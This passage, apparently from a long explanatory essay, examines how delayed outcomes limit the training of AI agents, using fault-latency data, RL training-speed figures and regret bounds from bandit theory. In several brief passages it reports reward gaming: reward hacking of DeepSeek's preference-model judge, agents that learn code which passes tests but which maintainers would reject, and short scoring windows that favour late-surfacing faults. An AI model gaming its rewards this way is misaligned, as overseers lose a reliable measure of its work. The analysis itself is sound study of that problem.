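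Many of these flaws were old. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, compared 2026 with a decade of public records. They found several times as many reports in 2026 of severe flaws that had survived ten years or more in widely used code, but no noticeable change in the time from report to fix. Users remain exposed until the fix arrives, but an agent can learn from the report alone.

A better search can make delays look longer because it uncovers many old faults at once. Suppose a company normally finds 100 faults a year, each about a month after it was introduced. An AI scan then finds another 100 that are ten years old. The average age at discovery rises from one month to about five years, although no fault took longer to find than it would have without the scan. Qu's data show a milder version of this effect. Bugs fixed in 2025 had an average lifetime of 2.8 years, compared with 2.1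 years for the whole history, because the 2025 fixes included a backlog of very old bugs.

None of these counts measures how long after release AI search finds the faults in new code, which would be the most useful figure for a learning agent. Outsiders can't see when a flaw entered the code of commercial software, so *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) uses the number of affected releases as a rough substitute for the flaw's age.

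Individual cases suggest that the delay could fall a long way for some kinds of fault. *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026), by the maintainer of the software-analysis program radare2, describes one such case. The project has more than a million lines of code and had been through years of fuzzing and other testing. Earlier in 2026 the maintainer had also fixed everything that an OpenAI security tool found. Two weeks after the maintainer applied to Anthropic's free scanning service, it returned 372 further reports, each with instructions for reproducing the fault, and the maintainer found no false alarms among them. If a scan can find years-old flaws in two weeks, developers who scan new code before release could learn of similar flaws within days.

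But this works best for faults that a program can demonstrate, such as a crash or a break-in. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* classifies 17.3% of the vulnerabilities published between January 2024 and September 2026 as types exposed to AI, and most of AI's documented discoveries are of those types. A scanner could also find the wrong renewal price if someone gave it the contract terms, but no scan of the code can show whether customers will dislike a correct invoice enough to leave.

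Faster discovery also leads to more fixes, and fixes have faults too. Hendrix and Faler cite November outages at Microsoft, the US Federal Aviation Administration, JPMorgan Chase and others as a sign that the rush to patch is causing failures.

### How long agent-written code lasts

Code written by agents is too new to have a long record. In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) made an early attempt to compare it with human code. They followed 648,959 lines that 2,794 merged pull requests had added to 215 open-source repositories. (A pull request is a proposed change, and merging accepts it into the project.) About half of the pull requests came from agents, mainly GitHub Copilot, OpenAI Codex and Devin. They timed each line from the merge until someone changed or deleted it, or until the end of 2025.

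Developers changed the agents' lines of code somewhat later than the human ones. With every pull request weighted equally, the rate of change among lines still untouched was 17% lower for agents' lines than for human lines in the same repository (hazard ratio 0.83). With every line weighted equally, the ratio was 0.91 and the difference was no longer statistically significant. A few huge pull requests dominate that calculation, including one that supplied 41.6% of Devin's lines.

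The difference also took time to appear. In the first 14 days after a merge the ratio was 1.01, so a two-week study would have found agents' code and human code equally durable. After 90 days it was 0.65. Merge dates may explain part of this, since most of the Copilot and Codex requests came later in the year than the human ones.

A changed line isn't necessarily faulty, because developers also change code to add features, tidy it or adapt it to new versions of other software. Rahman and colleagues classed 35.6% of the changes to agents' code as bug fixes, compared with 32.5% for human code, based on the messages attached to the changes. Improvements and new features made up a slightly larger share than bug fixes in both groups. An agent penalized for every later edit would learn to write code that nobody changes, perhaps by avoiding the parts of a program that developers edit often.

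At the end of 2025, 72% of the agents' lines of code were still as the agents had written them. Rahman and colleagues point out that code may stay unchanged because it works or because nobody has yet found what is wrong with it. They saw no sign that faults in agents' code surface later than faults in people's code, but they had tracked the typical unchanged line for only 218 days.

### Why "no bad result yet" is not a good result

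Latency is a distribution, and one typical figure hides most of it. A simple model assumes that each hidden fault has the same chance of surfacing on any given day, however long it has already been there. The delays then follow an exponential distribution, and the share of faults that surface within t days is

share surfaced = 1 − 2^(−t ÷ median delay)

The share counts only faults that eventually surface. If the median is 5 days, a 30-day window contains six 5-day periods, and half of the remaining faults surface in each, so 1 − 1/64, or 98%, surface within the window. If the median is 438 days, 4.6% surface within 30 days. With that same median, 29% would surface within 218 days, which is how long Rahman and colleagues had watched the typical unchanged line.

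Suppose that 10% of an agent's changes contain a fault that will eventually surface, and that one change has been in use for 30 days without a complaint. If such faults take a median of 5 days to surface, the probability that the change is faulty has dropped from 10% to 0.2%, and the company can reasonably call it a success. If the median is 438 days, the probability has dropped only to 9.6%, so the month without complaints is almost no evidence that the change works.

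Out of 10,000 such changes, 1,000 are faulty, and 46 of the faults surface within 30 days. If a company rewarded its agent for every change that drew no complaint in that time, it would reinforce the other 954 faulty changes.

Judging agents after 30 days could favour the worse of two agents. Suppose 4% of one agent's changes contain faults that surface with a median of 5 days, while 10% of another's contain equally serious faults that surface with a median of 438 days. After 30 days, the first agent has a visible failure rate of 3.9% and the second has one of about 0.5%. The second looks eight times as reliable, although its changes are two and a half times as likely to contain faults. Repeated training on such comparisons would favour faults that surface after the 30-day window ends.

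Real delays aren't exactly exponential. Ding and Le Goues describe their detection times as exponential, but the extremely small p-value from their test of the fit would normally be evidence against that. Callaghan and colleagues found that an exponential curve underestimates the number of very long-lived faults. The kernel data also suggest a longer tail than an exponential distribution has. Qu's average is 2.1 years, but an exponential distribution with the same median of 0.7 years would have an average of 1.0 year.

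A short window often catches more faults than the model predicts because so many surface in the first days. After that, faults surface more slowly than predicted, because the easy ones are gone and the rest tend to need an unusual input or a rare date to appear.

Results that have not yet arrived can also mislead researchers. In Qu's data, bugs introduced in 2010 lasted an average of 9.9 years, and those introduced in 2022 lasted only 0.8 years. Qu explains that much of this apparent improvement is not real, because no bug from 2022 could have lasted ten years by January 2026. Qu prefers to compare the share of bugs found within one year, which rose from 0% for those introduced in 2010 to 69% for those introduced in 2022.

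But this measure has the same weakness, since the 69% is a share of the 11,090 bugs from 2022 that developers had already fixed. If they find and fix another 3,000 later, the share will fall to 54%. The 0% for 2010 is also suspicious. It probably means that quick fixes are missing from the data because developers seldom recorded the origin of a bug in those years.

### Choosing how long to wait

A company that trains an agent on outcomes has to choose an observation window, the time it waits before it scores a piece of work. A longer window gives more accurate scores but fewer dependent cycles. Under the exponential model, and ignoring every other stage of the cycle, the choice looks like this:

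| Window | Most dependent cycles a year | Faults revealed, 5-day median | Faults revealed, 438-day median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 day | 365 | 13% | 0.2% |
| 7 days | 52 | 62% | 1.1% |
| 30 days | 12 | 98% | 4.6% |
| 90 days | 4 | Nearly 100% | 13% |
| 365 days | 1 | Nearly 100% | 44% |

A window of two or three weeks is a good compromise for quick faults, because 90% of them surface within 17 days. No window in the table works well for slow faults. It would take four years for 90% of them to surface, and the company would have replaced the agent several times by then.

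Different results can be measured over different windows. The billing company could score crashes after a month and renewals after a year, as long as it doesn't take a month without crashes as proof that the code has no faults. Giving each change its own window would be harder. Rahman and colleagues tried to predict, at the time of the merge, whether developers would next modify an agent-written file within a day, a week, a month or later. Their best score was 0.31, on a scale where random guessing scored 0.25.

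A company can also use unresolved cases without calling them good. Survival analysis, the method behind the hazard ratio above, counts each piece of work only for as long as someone has watched it. Suppose a company has watched 1,000 changes for at least 30 days, and 5 of them proved faulty in that time. Of those that were still clean, 400 are old enough for the company to have watched them for 60 days, and 4 of the 400 proved faulty in the second month. Dividing all 9 faults by 1,000 gives a failure rate of 0.9%, which is too low because most of the changes haven't had a second month yet. Survival analysis multiplies the share that stayed clean in each month:

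0.995 × 0.99 = 0.985

The estimated failure rate by day 60 is therefore 1.5%.

With such an estimate, a company can fairly compare two versions of an agent at the same age, but it can't tell which of the changes that have shown no fault so far are faulty. The estimate also extends only to the age of the oldest work. If the company has tracked no work for longer than 60 days, its records contain no evidence about a fault that appears when an annual contract renews.

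## The faster loop of training on automatically checked tasks

Before release, developers train agents on tasks that a program can score as soon as the agent finishes. Mathematics problems come with answers and coding tasks come with tests, so developers don't have to wait for a customer to complain or renew. Each training cycle then takes only as long as the agent needs to finish its attempts and the hardware needs to update the weights, which is often a matter of minutes.

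### One training step

*INTELLECT-3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the company Prime Intellect, describes how this works for coding. The training program picks a GitHub project with a known issue and copies it into several sandboxes, containers where the agent can edit files and run commands without affecting anything outside. The agent makes a separate attempt to fix the issue in each sandbox, with a limit of 200 turns per attempt. When it submits a fix, the project's tests run, and the attempt succeeds if the right tests change from failing to passing.

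All attempts in a group start from the same state, as *ROSE* (2026) explains in its account of GRPO. They still differ, because the agent picks each action at random according to the probabilities in its policy. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives the full formula for the advantage, which also divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the group's rewards spread:

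advantage = (reward of this attempt − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose two of eight attempts pass and earn 1, while the other six fail and earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each passing attempt then has an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.433 = +1.73, and each failing attempt has an advantage of −0.25 ÷ 0.433 = −0.58. The program uses these advantages to update the weights, then draws new tasks for the updated agent.

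Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare successes more weight. A single success among eight attempts would have an advantage of +2.65, while each of six successes among eight would have only +0.58. Some developers leave out the division, as *INTELLECT-3* does. *INTELLECT-3* also sorts problems by how often the agent solves them, to control the mix of easy and hard ones, and stops using a problem once every attempt at it succeeds.

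### How many steps fit in a day

DeepSeek trained an early reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for 10,400 steps in about 198 hours, or about 1,260 steps a day. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the model produced 8,192 attempts at a time, which the training program split into 16 batches of 512, one for each step. Each cycle of producing attempts and training on them therefore took 16 steps, and the model completed about 79 cycles a day, or 650 in total. Its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over the run. If each cycle had to wait 60 days for outcomes, a company would need more than a century to complete 650 of them, though it might need far fewer.

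*INTELLECT-3* reports a slower run with larger batches. Each step used 4,096 attempts and took about 1,500 seconds, or 58 steps a day. The system loaded new weights into the agent while attempts were still under way. Steps took more than twice as long without these mid-attempt updates. Some steps overlapped, since one attempt could span up to eight versions of the agent. Even if every attempt had spanned that many versions, the run would have completed about six dependent cycles a day, as many as an agent could complete in a year if each outcome took 60 days.

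Training steps can be quick on modest hardware too. In *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026), small models trained on two or three graphics processors (GPUs) took an average of 167 to 249 seconds per step. On coding tasks, Chen and colleagues measured 1.95 finished attempts per second in one run, so a batch of 512 attempts took 4.4 minutes.

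| Training run | Tasks | GPUs | Time per step | Steps per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *DeepSeek-R1* (R1-Zero model) | Mathematics, code, logic | 512 | 68 seconds | 1,260, with new attempts 79 times |
| *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* | Mathematics and puzzles | 2–3 | 167–249 seconds | 350–520 |
| Chen and colleagues | Coding | 256 | 4.4 minutes | 330 |
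| *INTELLECT-3* | Mathematics, code, research and others | 480 | 25 minutes | 58 |

The number of training steps varies widely. The research agent in *QUEST* (2026) trained for 80 steps. Each step made four updates to the weights, but the agent that did the tasks received the new weights only after the fourth. The coding agents in *Li²SAO* (2026) trained for 200 steps, with 256 attempts in each. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) describes a science and mathematics model that trained for about 6,000 steps on two GPUs, with up to 128 attempts per problem towards the end.

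### How real outcomes compare

The billing agent from earlier gets much less from its real outcomes, most of which are slow. The table below assumes one review per working day, and its three right-hand columns count only the wait for the result. Checked tasks range from six dependent cycles a day to DeepSeek's 79, if training continued all year.

| | Automatically checked task | Reviewer's verdict | Customer's complaint | Annual renewal |
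| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delay after the work ends | Seconds to minutes | Hours | 5 weeks | 1 year |
| Attempts from the same starting state | Usually 8–16, up to 128 | Usually 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Can the company reset the situation? | Yes | Yes, for the code | No | No |
| Dependent cycles per year | About 2,300–29,000 | About 250 | 10 | 1 |
| How well the score matches what people want | Only as well as the checks do | Fairly well, but reviewers miss hidden faults | A complaint usually means a real problem, but silence proves little | Closely, but budgets and competitors also affect it |

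### Why speed is only part of the advantage

Even if every customer said whether they would renew as soon as the agent finished, the company would still learn less from each customer than from each task in a sandbox. When a customer decides to leave, the company can't go back and have the agent handle the same invoice differently to find out whether the customer would have left anyway.

A task that can be reset shows what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. If the agent checks the price table in two of eight attempts, and only those two pass, the check probably helped, because the code and tests were the same every time. The group average also accounts for the task's difficulty. A failed attempt at a nearly impossible task has an advantage close to zero, so the update hardly penalizes it.

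With a single attempt per customer, the company has to compare each result with results from other customers. Suppose half its customers renew 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time, mostly because of their budgets. If the company could repeat its attempt many times with each customer, a renewal would have an advantage of +0.1 in the first half and +0.7 in the second (without dividing by the standard deviation). Since it can't, it compares everyone with the overall average of 60%, and every renewal gets +0.4. The agent therefore gets too much credit when an easy customer renews and too much blame when a difficult one doesn't.

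These errors cancel out over many customers, but they make each update noisier. The average squared advantage rises from 0.15 to 0.24 in this example, so the company needs roughly 1.6 times as many outcomes for an equally precise update. It could remove some of this added noise by estimating each customer's chance of renewing from past records.

Resetting also means that a failed attempt in a sandbox uses only some computing time, which matters most for tasks the agent rarely gets right. If it succeeds in 1% of attempts, a group of eight attempts has an 8% chance of containing a success, while a group of 128 has a 72% chance. Chen and colleagues discarded 60% of the attempts they started in one run, mostly because other attempts had finished sooner, which no company could do with its customers' work.

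A sandbox can restore only what it contains. Prime Intellect prepared more than 20,000 containers with GitHub projects already installed, and *INTELLECT-3* reports that a new sandbox is ready in under ten seconds. A company can also save a snapshot of a real task and run extra attempts from it. But if the task is to change billing code, the snapshot will include the code without the customer, so the extra attempts can't show how the customer would respond.

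Records of past work can be reused to train new models. In *Replay, Don't Resample*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained three small expert models on mathematics, search and database queries for 300 steps each, which produced about 460,000 scored attempts. They then trained one new model on all these records in their original order, without running any new attempts, and used the finished experts to guide it token by token. The new model clearly beat models trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on all three subjects, and training it took about a seventh of the computing used to train the experts.

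The order of the records mattered more than their number, and the results got worse when Yue and colleagues shuffled them. The new model started from the same weights as the experts and trained on the same records in the same order, so it stayed close to the versions that had produced each record. At most 4% of tokens hit the clipping limit. A company could likewise train a new agent on old customer outcomes in their original order. This would save the cost of repeating the work, but the records would still contain only what earlier agents had done.

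### Where the fast loop slows down

Doing a task may be slow even when checking it is quick. *RollPacker* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues) reports that, in tests with a model of 14 billion weights, producing attempts took about 70% of each training step and scoring them took 5% to 13%. *PEARL* (2026) reports that, on software issues, producing attempts took 81.8% of the running time, even though it used four times as many GPUs as updating the weights.

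A few slow attempts cause much of this. A synchronous system has to wait for the longest responses before it updates the weights, and the longest that Gao and colleagues recorded were 25 to 32 times as long as a typical one.

RollPacker reduces the wait by starting more attempts than it needs. To get eight attempts at each of 100 tasks, it might start ten at each of 125 and keep those that finish first. It queues the slow tasks and later runs them in their own batch, so the agent still trains on them. Most steps then finish quickly, and an occasional one takes a long time. With other changes to how the GPUs share the work, training ran 2.03 to 2.56 times as fast as with veRL, a common open-source system, and accuracy was almost the same.

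Other systems update the weights once enough attempts have finished, accepting that some of the data comes from somewhat older weights. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) reports that this roughly doubled training speed. Updating early can also leave too many short attempts in a batch, since those finish first. The training system in *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) therefore builds up a stock of attempts before the first update and mixes short and long ones in each batch. In *Li²SAO*, where a coding attempt can last an hour, the agent can switch to newer weights between steps of the same attempt.

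These methods keep the hardware busy, but none of them lets the agent learn from an attempt before it ends. In one run by Chen and colleagues, the slowest attempt of a step took 7,500 seconds, or just over two hours. If every step had to wait that long, only 11 would fit in a day. The limit gets tighter as tasks get longer:

dependent cycles per year ≤ 8,760 ÷ hours per attempt

If each attempt takes a day, training can go through at most 365 cycles a year, and if each takes a month, at most 12. An automatically checked task that takes a month gives feedback only slightly sooner than a customer complaint that arrives after five weeks, though developers can still reset the task. Agents usually work much faster than people, so a project that would take a person a month may take an agent far less time. But if the task includes a month-long laboratory experiment, a faster model won't shorten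 it much.

### Why long tasks are also harder to learn

Long tasks cause problems besides the wait for results. The horizon of a task is the number of successive decisions it requires. Ordinary tasks with longer horizons also tend to require harder reasoning, so it is difficult to tell which of the two causes trouble. *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) separates them by using tasks with identical decision rules and reasoning that differ only in how many actions the agent has to take.

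A longer horizon alone made training severely unstable. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of exploration, because the agent rarely finds a complete solution, and of credit assignment, which means working out which actions led to the outcome. Reducing the horizon made training more stable and improved performance. Models trained this way also performed better on longer versions of the tasks.

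Exploration gets much harder as tasks get longer. If an agent gets each step right 90% of the time and must get every step right, it completes 35% of ten-step tasks, 0.5% of fifty-step tasks and about one in 38,000 hundred-step tasks. *h1* (2025) proves for a similar simplified model that if the agent trains only on full-length tasks with a pass-or-fail score, the batch size needed for useful learning grows exponentially with task length. Starting with short tasks and gradually lengthening them avoids this exponential growth. *KLong* (2026) applies a similar idea by extending time limits as training progresses.

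Allowing an agent more interactions doesn't always help. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) reports that training with a fixed limit of 50 interactions gave better results on AppWorld, whose tasks may involve several apps, but was unstable on BFCL, another agent benchmark.

A long horizon and a late outcome can occur separately, but an agent that ran a year-long sales campaign would face both.

### How much each attempt teaches

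A pass-or-fail score also carries very little information. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated how little in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay published by Oxford AIGI, a research group on AI governance. The estimate concerned the models of 2024 and 2025. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token of existing text, and Ord put the information available at up to 16 bits per token early on and about 3 bits later. In reinforcement learning, the model may produce thousands of tokens before it gets a single score. If the agent succeeds with probability p, a pass-or-fail score carries on average

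information = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

This reaches its maximum of 1 bit when p is 50%. Ord considered attempts of more than 10,000 tokens typical of reasoning models then, and at that length the model gets less than 0.0001 bits per token. For the longest agent tasks of the time, Ord guessed a million tokens per attempt, which gives less than a millionth of a bit per token.

Ord warned that these figures are upper limits. A model may not absorb everything in its pre-training text, and much of that text is of little use, whereas knowing whether it succeeded at its task is nearly always useful. Partial scores could also give more than one bit of information. Ord's best guess was that reinforcement learning would keep producing deep skills in the areas developers trained on but would produce fewer unexpected skills in other areas.

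Reinforcement learning has continued to improve models' coding. Chen and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that it was a major reason Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, scored 69.2% on the software benchmark SWE-bench Pro. Developers have also found ways to get more training signal from each attempt. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) reports that about 95% of attempts were usable for training with its denser score, compared with about 0.2% when only the final outcome counted.

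Another method is distillation, in which a student model learns to match a stronger model's choice of tokens. Yue and colleagues note that the developers of Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4 both use it to combine several expert models into one. The student gets a signal for every token instead of one score at the end. But in this approach the experts first have to learn their skills by reinforcement learning. Distillation can quickly pass on what an expert has learned from renewals, but it doesn't shorten the year it takes to observe those renewals.

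The information formula also applies to late outcomes. If 1% of an agent's renewals fail, each renewal gives the company an average of only 0.08 bits of information about whether the agent did its job, after a year's wait.

### What passing the checks leaves out

A program can reward only what it measures. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with equally weighted rewards for correct final answers and for following a required format. The model became very good at mathematics, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For the next model, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that, in a separate test on a smaller model, this reward kept the language consistent, as readers wanted, but slightly lowered the coding score.

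When another model scores such qualities, the agent can learn to exploit that model's flaws, which researchers call reward hacking. This happened when DeepSeek used a model trained on preferences to judge helpfulness. The reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell, so DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final stage of training.

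For code, the gap appears when a change passes the tests but the project's maintainers would refuse to merge it. A fix can pass while it duplicates an existing function, ignores the project's conventions or handles only the cases that the tests cover. Suppose two of eight attempts pass, and a maintainer would merge only one of them. If the tests set the score, both have an advantage of +1.73. If the maintainer's decision set the score, the fix worth merging would have +2.65 and the other −0.38. Training on the tests therefore makes the agent more likely to write a kind of code that training on the maintainer's decisions would have taught it to avoid.

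A maintainer's decision is a better score than test results, but it can still turn out to be wrong. The billing agent's renewal fault passed both the tests and the review.

A fast loop also repeats such mistakes quickly. At DeepSeek's rate of 79 rounds a day, an agent would complete about 2,760 training rounds in the five weeks before the first customer complained about an invoice.

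## How many cycles an agent needs

If outcomes take 60 days, an agent gets about six dependent cycles a year. How severely that limits the agent depends on whether it needs three cycles or hundreds. Theorists have studied how many cycles a learner needs in simplified settings, and most measure success by regret, the total reward the learner loses compared with making the best choice from the start. Suppose the best way of explaining a price change satisfies 90% of customers. An agent that explains it to 1,000 customers in a way that satisfies 85% will satisfy 850 instead of 900, so its regret is 50 satisfied customers.

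A few cycles are nearly enough for an agent to choose among known options, but a long task full of unfamiliar decisions may need a new cycle for every few steps. The formulas here leave out constant factors and logarithms, so the worked numbers show how the number of cycles grows but don't predict how many an agent will need.

### Delay in a stable world and in a changing one

In the simplest setting, a learner makes a series of decisions and sees the result of each one some number of decisions later. The problem is stochastic if each option's results always follow the same odds, and adversarial if the results can change in any way, including the worst way for the learner. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, showed that delay adds to regret in stochastic problems and multiplies it in adversarial ones.

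Their bound for stochastic problems is

regret with delay ≤ regret without delay + sum over options of (gap × most results outstanding at once)

where the gap is how much worse an option is than the best one, on average. The extra cost is limited because old results never go out of date. The method that achieves the bound stores the results for each option in a queue. Inside it runs an ordinary learning algorithm, which takes a stored result whenever it wants to try an option. Only when the queue for that option is empty does the method try the option for real, and it keeps doing so until a result arrives.

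Suppose the billing company has two ways of explaining a price change, which satisfy 90% and 85% of customers, and doesn't know which is better. It sends 10,000 explanations a day and learns each result after 60 days, so 600,000 results are outstanding at any time. If it splits the first 60 days evenly, it uses the worse explanation 300,000 times, and 15,000 fewer customers are satisfied than if it had used the better one throughout. *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and colleagues, 2025) gives a tighter bound that produces the same figure and matches the known minimum for constant delays. This loss occurs only once, so it amounts to 0.4% of the explanations sent in a year and 0.04% of those sent in ten years.

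For adversarial problems, Joulani and colleagues run a separate copy of the learner for every outstanding result. Each copy waits for its result before acting again, so it learns as it would without delay, but the copies don't share what they learn. With 99 results outstanding, 100 copies each make a hundredth of the decisions. If regret without delay grows as √T over T decisions, the total regret across the copies grows as 100 × √(T/100) = 10√T, which is ten times as much.

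Joulani and colleagues could not prove that this was the best possible when the learner sees results only for the options it tried. Later researchers found better methods and matching lower bounds. For K options, T decisions and a total delay of D (the delays of all the decisions added together), Schlisselberg and colleagues give

regret ≈ √(TK) + √D

If every result is d decisions late, D is d × T. Dividing by T gives the average loss per decision:

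average regret ≈ √(K/T) + √(d/T)

More customers shrink the first term but not the second, because doubling the traffic doubles both d and T. The second term therefore depends only on time:

average regret from delay ≈ √(delay ÷ period)

Over a year, √(delay/period) is 0.41 for a 60-day delay and 0.02 for a five-hour delay, on a scale where 1 means losing the full reward every time. If waiting takes up the whole cycle, this equals 1/√n, where n is the number of dependent cycles in the period.

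A coin-toss example shows why more customers don't help. Suppose a coin toss every 60 days decides which of the two explanations works for the next 60 days, while the other fails completely. Even a company with a million customers a day sees only six tosses a year. It learns each result only when the period is over, so it is right half the time on average. Whichever explanation wins more of the six tosses is right 66% of the time on average, so the regret is 0.16 per decision. This is smaller than the formula's 0.41 because the formula ignores constants. With five-hour periods, there are 1,752 tosses a year, the explanation that wins more of them is right only 51% of the time on average, and the regret is 0.01.

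The measure compares the company with the single explanation that was best over the whole year, so it doesn't count what the company loses by failing to switch explanations at the right moments. In the coin-toss world, the company fails half its customers at either speed.

Real customers are neither perfectly stable nor out to defeat the company. Masoudian, Zimmert and Seldin (2022) point out in *A Best-of-Both-Worlds Algorithm for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* that nobody usually knows in advance which description is closer. Schlisselberg and colleagues' algorithm handles both cases. It first treats the world as stable and gradually rejects options that look worse, but still tries them occasionally in case they have improved. If the results stop fitting a stable world, it switches to an adversarial method. A company could likewise keep sending the rejected explanation to a few customers,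 though it would still notice a change in their preferences 60 days late.

Zimmert and Seldin showed earlier that a learner can ignore a few extremely late results with little loss in performance, and Masoudian and colleagues prove that no method can do much better in an adversarial setting. Ignoring late results works there because every result is evidence about the same options. But a billing agent that ignored renewals because they come late would never learn about renewals. The bounds also assume that the learner gets no information before the final result, and early signals can lower them.

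### Choosing among fixed options in a few batches

Medicine has the same problem as the billing company. A clinical trial treats a group of patients at once, waits for the results and then designs the next stage. Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues (2016), in *Batched Bandit Problems*, asked how much a trial loses by learning in a few large batches instead of after every patient. (A bandit problem is one in which a learner repeatedly chooses among fixed options with unknown rewards, like a gambler facing a row of slot machines.)

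Their policy gives both treatments equally often in each batch and then tests whether one is clearly better. If so, every later patient gets it. If the tests never settle the matter, the last batch gets whichever treatment has the better average. Gao, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*, extended this to any number of options by dropping the clearly inferior ones after each batch. With M batches and T decisions, the worst-case regret grows as

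T^(1/(2 − 2^(1−M)))

For a million decisions, the formula gives:

| Batches | Exponent | Worst-case regret | Time spent waiting, if results take 60 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1,000,000 | None |
| 2 | 2/3 | 10,000 | 60 days |
| 3 | 4/7 | 2,700 | 120 days |
| 5 | 16/31 | 1,250 | 240 days |
| A result after every decision | 1/2 | 1,000 | None, because results are instant |

Five batches lose only a quarter more than instant feedback. The two-batch figure follows from how small a difference the first batch can detect. Averages over n trials can reveal a difference of about 1/√n between two options, so 10,000 trials reveal a difference of about 0.01. If the first batch has 10,000 decisions, the company loses at most 10,000 in it. If the difference is too small to detect, the company then loses at most 0.01 on each of the roughly one million remaining decisions, or about 10,000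 again. A smaller first batch would miss larger differences, and a larger one would use bad options for too long.

With three batches, the company can make the first one much smaller. The best schedule ends the first batch after about 2,700 decisions and the second after about 139,000. The first batch reveals differences between options larger than about 1/52, so using the options that remain can add a loss of at most about 139,000 ÷ 52, or 2,700, in the second. The second batch reveals differences larger than about 1/373, which limits the loss in the third to about another 2,700.

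Gao and colleagues proved that no method can do much better, even one that adjusts its batch sizes to the results so far. The number of batches needed to match instant feedback grows only as log log T, where T is the number of decisions. With base-2 logarithms, log log T is 4.3 for a million decisions and 4.9 for a billion.

The company needs more batches if it wants to lose very little whenever one option is obviously better. A learner with instant feedback spots a large difference almost at once. If feedback comes in M batches instead, Gao and colleagues' bound on the loss in this case is about T^(1/M) times as large, where T is the number of decisions. For a million decisions, that factor is 1,000 with two batches, 100 with three, 16 with five and 4 with ten.

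Perchet and colleagues also ran simulations, some with data from a clinical trial, and found that their policies did well with very few batches. They concluded that clinical practice would need only small changes to come close to the best possible result.

But a busy company can't follow the ideal schedule exactly. At 10,000 customers a day, it reaches 2,700 decisions on the first day, but the results come two months later. Unless it stops serving customers while it waits, its first batch will have 600,000 decisions. The delay therefore adds a one-off loss to the regret in the table, as it did in the stable world.

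The larger restriction is that the options must be few and known in advance. A company choosing among ten versions of an agent's instructions could find a good one in two or three cycles. But regret also grows with the square root of the number of options. In a task with 100 steps and ten possible actions at each, every complete plan would count as an option, giving 10^100 options. A learner can manage such a task only by learning it in parts, and then the order of the parts matters.

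### Tasks with many dependent steps

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022) studied tasks of this kind in *Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*. In each deployment, the developer releases one policy and collects N rollouts from it before changing it, so each deployment is one dependent cycle. The aim is to reach a nearly optimal policy in as few deployments as possible, however badly the agent performs along the way. N can be large, but it must be the same for every deployment and must not grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

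They proved that in the worst case the number of deployments is at least about

H ÷ log_d(N × H)

where H is the horizon and d is the dimension, meaning how many numbers it takes to describe a situation and an action. In the hard cases used in the proof, d is roughly the number of choices at each step. With a horizon of 100, a dimension of 10 and a million rollouts per deployment, N × H is 10^8, its logarithm to base 10 is 8, and the agent needs 12.5 deployments. At 60 days each, they take about two years.

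The hard cases resemble a maze. At each step, one of ten doors leads on and the other nine lead to dead ends, and the only choice that affects the reward comes near the end. An agent that knows nothing has to guess. Of a million attempts, about 100,000 get through the first door, 10,000 through the second and one through the sixth. The results show the agent the right doors for about six steps. In the next deployment it walks straight through those and spends its million attempts guessing at the next six. It can't practise step 50 in the first deployment because none of its attempts get there. (The formula allows eight steps per deployment instead of six because the proof includes a safety margin.)

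Huang and colleagues note that patients may refuse to continue if the first stage of a treatment doesn't work, which leaves doctors with too few cases to learn what works in the second stage. Similarly, if an agent looks after customers for a year and its first invoices drive most of them away, it has few customers left from whom to learn how to handle renewals.

The full theorem gives a lower number than the shorthand formula:

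deployments > (H − 2) ÷ (2 × log_d(N × H), with the logarithm rounded up)

In the example this is 6.1, so the agent needs at least seven deployments, which take 14 months. With fewer, there is some problem on which the agent has at least an 18% chance of failing to find a nearly optimal policy. Huang and colleagues also describe a method that needs no more than H deployments if some policy can reach every part of the problem. It learns one step per deployment, so the example would take 100 deployments, or more than 16 years. The number needed in the worst case is therefore between seven and 100.

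These figures apply to agents that vary their behaviour within a deployment. If the agent always does the same thing in the same situation, the minimum rises to (d − 1)(H − 1)/2, or about 446 deployments in the example, however many rollouts it collects in each. Language models have an advantage because they rarely make two identical attempts. A company can also add variation by running several policies side by side in the same deployment.

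Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Near-Optimal Regret Bounds for Multi-batch Reinforcement Learning*, connected these long tasks with the choice among fixed options. For A possible actions at each step and E attempts in total, keeping regret near its minimum takes at least about

H ÷ log_A(E) + log log E

batches. The second term is the small number of batches needed to choose among options, and the first is the cost of finding out how the task works. With 100 steps, ten actions and a million attempts, the terms are 16.7 and 4.3, so most of the cycles go into reaching the later steps.

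### More attempts or more cycles

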